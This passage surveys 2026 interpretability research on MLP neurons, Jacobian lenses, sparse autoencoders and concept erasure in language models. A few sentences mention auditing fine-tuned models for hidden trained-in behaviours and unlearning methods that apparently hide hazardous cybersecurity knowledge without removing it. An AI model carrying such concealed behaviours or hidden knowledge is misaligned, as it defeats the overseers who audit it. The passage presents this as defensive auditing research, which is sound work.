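The method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, calculates an average Jacobian Jᵢ for each cluster, and adds these Jacobians together using learned weights wᵢ, which can be negative. It also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters spurious tokens out of the readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

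The J++ lens is still one matrix per layer, so it cannot be right for every cluster. In the example above, the tokens with positive b and those with negative b could form two clusters. Giving all the weight to the positive cluster would make the readout for (0, 1) exact, at 4 and 1, but the readout for (0, −1) would become −4 and −1, further from the truth than before.

The J++ lens uses labelled examples to specify which cases matter. Its weights are chosen to make it show known intermediate steps, such as "heart" for a question about the organ that pumps blood. The lens may therefore work best for the kinds of reasoning its designers already had in mind. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried it on a different problem, finding hidden behaviours trained into a model. The lens made differences between the two models' weights easier to read in all 12 settings, but its results on differences between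 the models' activations were mixed.

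## Individual neurons reconsidered

Sparse autoencoders add a dictionary to the model under study, natural language autoencoders add a second language model, and the Jacobian lens adds an averaged matrix. In 2026, several groups returned to MLP neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. These groups argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they measured in the wrong place and partly because they studied what activates a neuron and neglected its effects.

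### A grammar circuit of about 200 neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that is enough to produce one behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". Harder examples put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure, m, is the model's score for the correct form of the verb minus its score for the other form.

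They evaluated each circuit in two ways. For faithfulness, they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and checked how much of m was left. For completeness, they replaced the units inside the circuit instead. Both use the same formula:

score = (m after replacement − m with all units replaced) / (m in the intact model − m with all units replaced)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with all units replaced, a circuit that produces 3.6 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.9.

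For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the units and 40 others to test them. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions. With the better of two selection methods, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, which made neurons about as sparse as SAE latents. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the circuit sizes count a neuron separately at each token. The difference in circuit size was similar in Gemma 2 2B.

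The difference arises because each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the output. That vector usually has a non-zero number in all 4,096 output dimensions, so a step that can be described with one neuron may need thousands of output dimensions. Earlier circuit studies compared SAEs with the output dimensions, which made neurons look worse than they are.

The nonlinearity comes before the matrix, so the neurons are where individual axes have a reason to matter. In recent models it is usually a product:

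activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

Here g and u are the dot products of the incoming vector with the neuron's two weight vectors. When g is 4, SiLU(g) is 3.93, and the activation is 7.86 if u is 2 and −7.86 if u is −2. When g is −4, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only −0.14 if u is 2. The model does this multiplication separately for each neuron, so rotating the axes first would change the result, as with ReLU. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can take large values of either sign, and a large negative value pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

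### Estimating which neurons matter

Switching off 459,000 neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from derivatives. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the derivative of m with respect to that activation. This fails when an effect levels off. Suppose a later step caps values at 1. If the activation rises from 0 to 2, the step's output rises from 0 to 1, but the derivative at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

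Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the derivative over points between the two activations. In this example the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. But the method needs a backward pass for each point (Arora and colleagues used ten) and can be noisy in deep models.

Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed factor. The step in the example turned 2 into 1, so its factor is 0.5, and a single backward pass gives the right estimate of 1. In Llama, the fixed factors come from the normalisation step's divisor, the attention weights and the 1/(1 + e^−g) in SiLU. A gated neuron also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Backpropagating through both would count the neuron's contribution twice, so RelP halves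 the derivative there. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to choose neurons and tested the circuits on the original model.

RelP found smaller circuits of neurons than integrated gradients did, which removed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents. So some of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from the selection method.

### From Dallas to Austin

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, since each of the 200 neurons could serve unrelated functions in other texts. Arora and colleagues therefore also examined what individual neurons do when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

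RelP selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six categories in a different model. To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

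They then took one neuron from the "say a capital" group and scaled it on 50 similar questions. In most of them, this alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state. So one neuron can have a large effect that matches its description. But the explanation of the Dallas example leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and they had already excluded 12 others by hand from all their circuits. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

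### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token.

The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2, for example, perplexity would rise by about 6 per cent.

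The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the model could not do without a fixed 92 per cent of its neurons. The experiment shows only that weak activations contribute little on average. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Goodfire's result bears on an old disagreement about how to judge a neuron. In 2023, Adam Jermyn rated neurons across their whole range of activity, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Goodfire's result is a reason to focus on the strongest examples instead, since the model depends on them most. However, a small rise in average loss could still hide greater damage on rare kinds of text.

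To work out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which components activate it and which components use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which other tests put to use:

- A model that saw only the description could predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
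- Activations predicted from the description, token by token, repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This test covered only strong activations.
- Text written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron's subject, so even a vague description could do well. For example, one neuron responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. A description that left out tornadoes would probably lose little accuracy on random text. The test with predicted activations is harder because it depends on how active the neuron is at each token.

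The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer models to explain and anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text is only indirect evidence about such situations. The post also notes that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques would work on closed models with secret architectures.

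### Another explanation for polysemantic neurons

If neurons are this easy to describe, researchers need to explain why so many of them looked polysemantic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, proposes an explanation called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training, then to things related to those. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

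Under superposition, a largely arbitrary set of features can share a neuron, as long as they seldom occur together. In Cammarata's account, the features that share a neuron are connected, and researchers can find the connection by following the neuron through training.

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when a network is short of neurons. Cammarata tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier with some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a version with newer architectural features and the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The larger ones had separate neurons for each kind of car. The smaller ones had a single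 neuron for many kinds, but their neurons did not combine unrelated concepts.

The toy models of 2022 combined unrelated features when they were short of space. But those features were independent, so the networks had no broader concept, such as "car", to represent instead. Both results could be true, in which case how a language model behaves would depend on how closely its features are related.

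Evidence against neurons also comes from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet more completely and understandably than single neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012 and lacks the later architectural features, so this result doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about newer networks.

Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, so Cammarata counts these "poles" separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

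Much of this difference may come from newer models and better tools, or from how a job is defined. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether this counts as one job or several is a matter of judgement. Cammarata says that the percentages depend on such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A fairer comparison with 2023 would have raters score old and new neurons by the same rules, without knowing which were which.

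The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that the two ideas are distinct. Even if every neuron had one clear job, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their output vectors to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Unless most neurons repeat one another's concepts, those vectors must overlap, and the stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions.

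### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about password-cracking software and in one about the author of a Gospel. The software is John the Ripper, and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

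Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The two researchers read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Whether the "John" neuron is polysemantic depends on the definition, because it responds to unrelated inputs but has a single output. Under the definition of Barez and colleagues, it would count as polysemantic if changing its activation affected the model's answers about both passwords and Gospels, which it presumably does. The figure of 1 per cent therefore doesn't contradict the older finding that many neurons respond to unrelated texts. An auditor who wants to change what a model writes may care mostly about the neuron's output, but one who uses the neuron to detect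 discussion of password cracking would get false positives from text about the Bible.

The Jacobian lens could also miss a second concept that no single token expresses.

Shone and Dunlap revisit two more objections to studying individual neurons. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers the objection that layers might represent the same concept differently, so that findings about neurons in one layer would not carry over to another. The second objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, was correct in that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it.

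The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts, when the neuron's gate opens. An ordinary steering vector pushes the model in the same direction at every token the researcher chooses. They selected neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on each neuron's most activating passages, automatic description and lens readouts.

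These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The earlier comparisons of SAEs with linear probes gave the same order, so neurons seem most useful for detection when no labels are available. They did better at steering, where they matched trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

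In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A low score on a test of that knowledge would not show whether it was hidden or removed, because the model gives wrong answers in both cases.

### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether they generalise, using 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of each MLP block. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, Goodfire's figure.

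In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, so the number needed still rose steeply.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
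| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The fixed percentage is slightly stricter for large models, which start with a lower loss. A rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. This might account for some of the increase, but hardly for a factor of 20.

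These counts are consistent with the grammar circuit of 200 neurons. That circuit only had to preserve the choice between two verb forms, and Arora and colleagues replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. In Goodfire's test, the neurons that were kept had to preserve all of the model's predictions with the others set to zero. So one behaviour may have a short explanation even if a complete account of a single token would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

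The counts are also no evidence that the neurons are hard to interpret, since a model could use 286,000 neurons and each could have a clear function. But they make it harder to argue that researchers can understand a large model just by reading its neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, while the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for the same family use a target of 10 to 150 latents. The comparison is rough, because replacing activations with those SAEs' reconstructions may raise the loss by more than 2.9 per cent.

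Goodfire's 92.2 per cent also leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12 per cent. The model is still sparser than any Gemma 3 model in the comparison, but by a smaller margin than with Goodfire's figure.

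### Neurons that see only some of the text

Mixture-of-experts models may have neurons that are easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found expert neurons much less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The router sends each expert a restricted set of related tokens, so its neurons have fewer unrelated things to respond to. The paper suggests interpreting whole experts instead of individual neurons.

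Suppose a neuron in one expert of a mixture-of-experts model has weights that would make it respond to closing brackets in code and to certain French endings. If the router never sends French text to that expert, the neuron will appear to detect only brackets. In one sense it does, because it never processes French in this model. But the same neuron in a dense model would look just as specific if you tested it only on code.

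inneratom-ai checked for this effect in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors, in place of the router. The neurons' strongest activations then fell on almost as few distinct tokens as before. Much of their apparent specificity in those models therefore came from sorting the text. The check did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not apply there. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models looked roughly similar in Goodfire's audits, which would count against a large effect. The planned second part of inneratom-ai's work is a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim.

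### Reading concepts from ranges of values

Goodfire concentrates on a neuron's extreme values. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also uses the middle of the range, on the assumption that one unit can represent different concepts at different activation strengths. What it calls neurons are dimensions of a layer's output vector, not hidden units of an MLP block.

For each dimension and concept, the method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the dimension's values on texts about that concept. The concept's range runs from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, which covers nearly 99 per cent of the values if they are Gaussian. To erase a concept, the researchers set a dimension to zero only when its value fell within this range. They compared this with setting the same dimensions to zero on every input.

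The table gives the drop in classification accuracy in percentage points. AG News has four kinds of news story and DBPedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia article. The researchers edited half of the dimensions in GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, choosing those with the highest activations for the target concept.

| | Target concept, whole dimension | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole dimension | Other concepts, range only |
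|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges damaged the target concept about as much as using whole dimensions did, and damaged the other concepts less. It also raised Llama's perplexity on AG News less, from 7.0 to about 8.0 rather than 12.8. But in Llama the other concepts still lost 48 to 66 points, so their ranges must overlap a good deal with the target's. The paper describes the overlap as minimal, which fits GPT-2 better than Llama. Such wide ranges make overlap likely. If two concepts have the same spread, 93 per cent of one concept's values fall within the other's range when their means are one standard deviation apart, and 31 per cent do when the means are three standard deviations apart.

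Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used the same idea to compare hidden-state dimensions with SAE latents. Their separability score is 0 if a unit's values have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On DBPedia, the dimensions of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.405, while latents averaged 0.621 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 in one with about 65,000. The score counts a unit as perfectly separated if it is active for only one concept, which favours latents that are rarely active. Because the comparison used hidden-state dimensions, it doesn't show that SAE latents are better than MLP neurons.

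Fereidouni and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing range with a probability. If a value is three times as common for the target concept as for the only alternative, it has a 75 per cent probability of belonging to the target, so their method reduces it by 75 per cent. This method erased concepts more selectively on SAE latents than on dimensions in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole units to zero, latents did better in only 19 of 40. AURA, an older method that reduces a unit's values according to how well the unit detects the concept, did better on latents in all 40. The better separation of latents therefore helped the two methods that weaken units but not the one that sets them to zero.

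Like Levinson's classifier, these methods estimate how common a value is for each kind of text, but they do so for each dimension separately. Suppose dimension 5 is usually near 2 for sport and 6 for business, while dimension 9 is usually near 6 for sport and 2 for business. Either way, the pool contains a value near 2 and one near 6, so a pooled classifier can't distinguish the subjects, but a classifier that uses either dimension alone can.

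Pooling also changes which values count as extreme. An activation of 0.5 is exceptional for a neuron that rarely exceeds 0.1, but it would be ordinary in a pool that includes more active neurons. Conversely, outlier dimensions in the residual stream stand out in the pool even when their values are normal for them.
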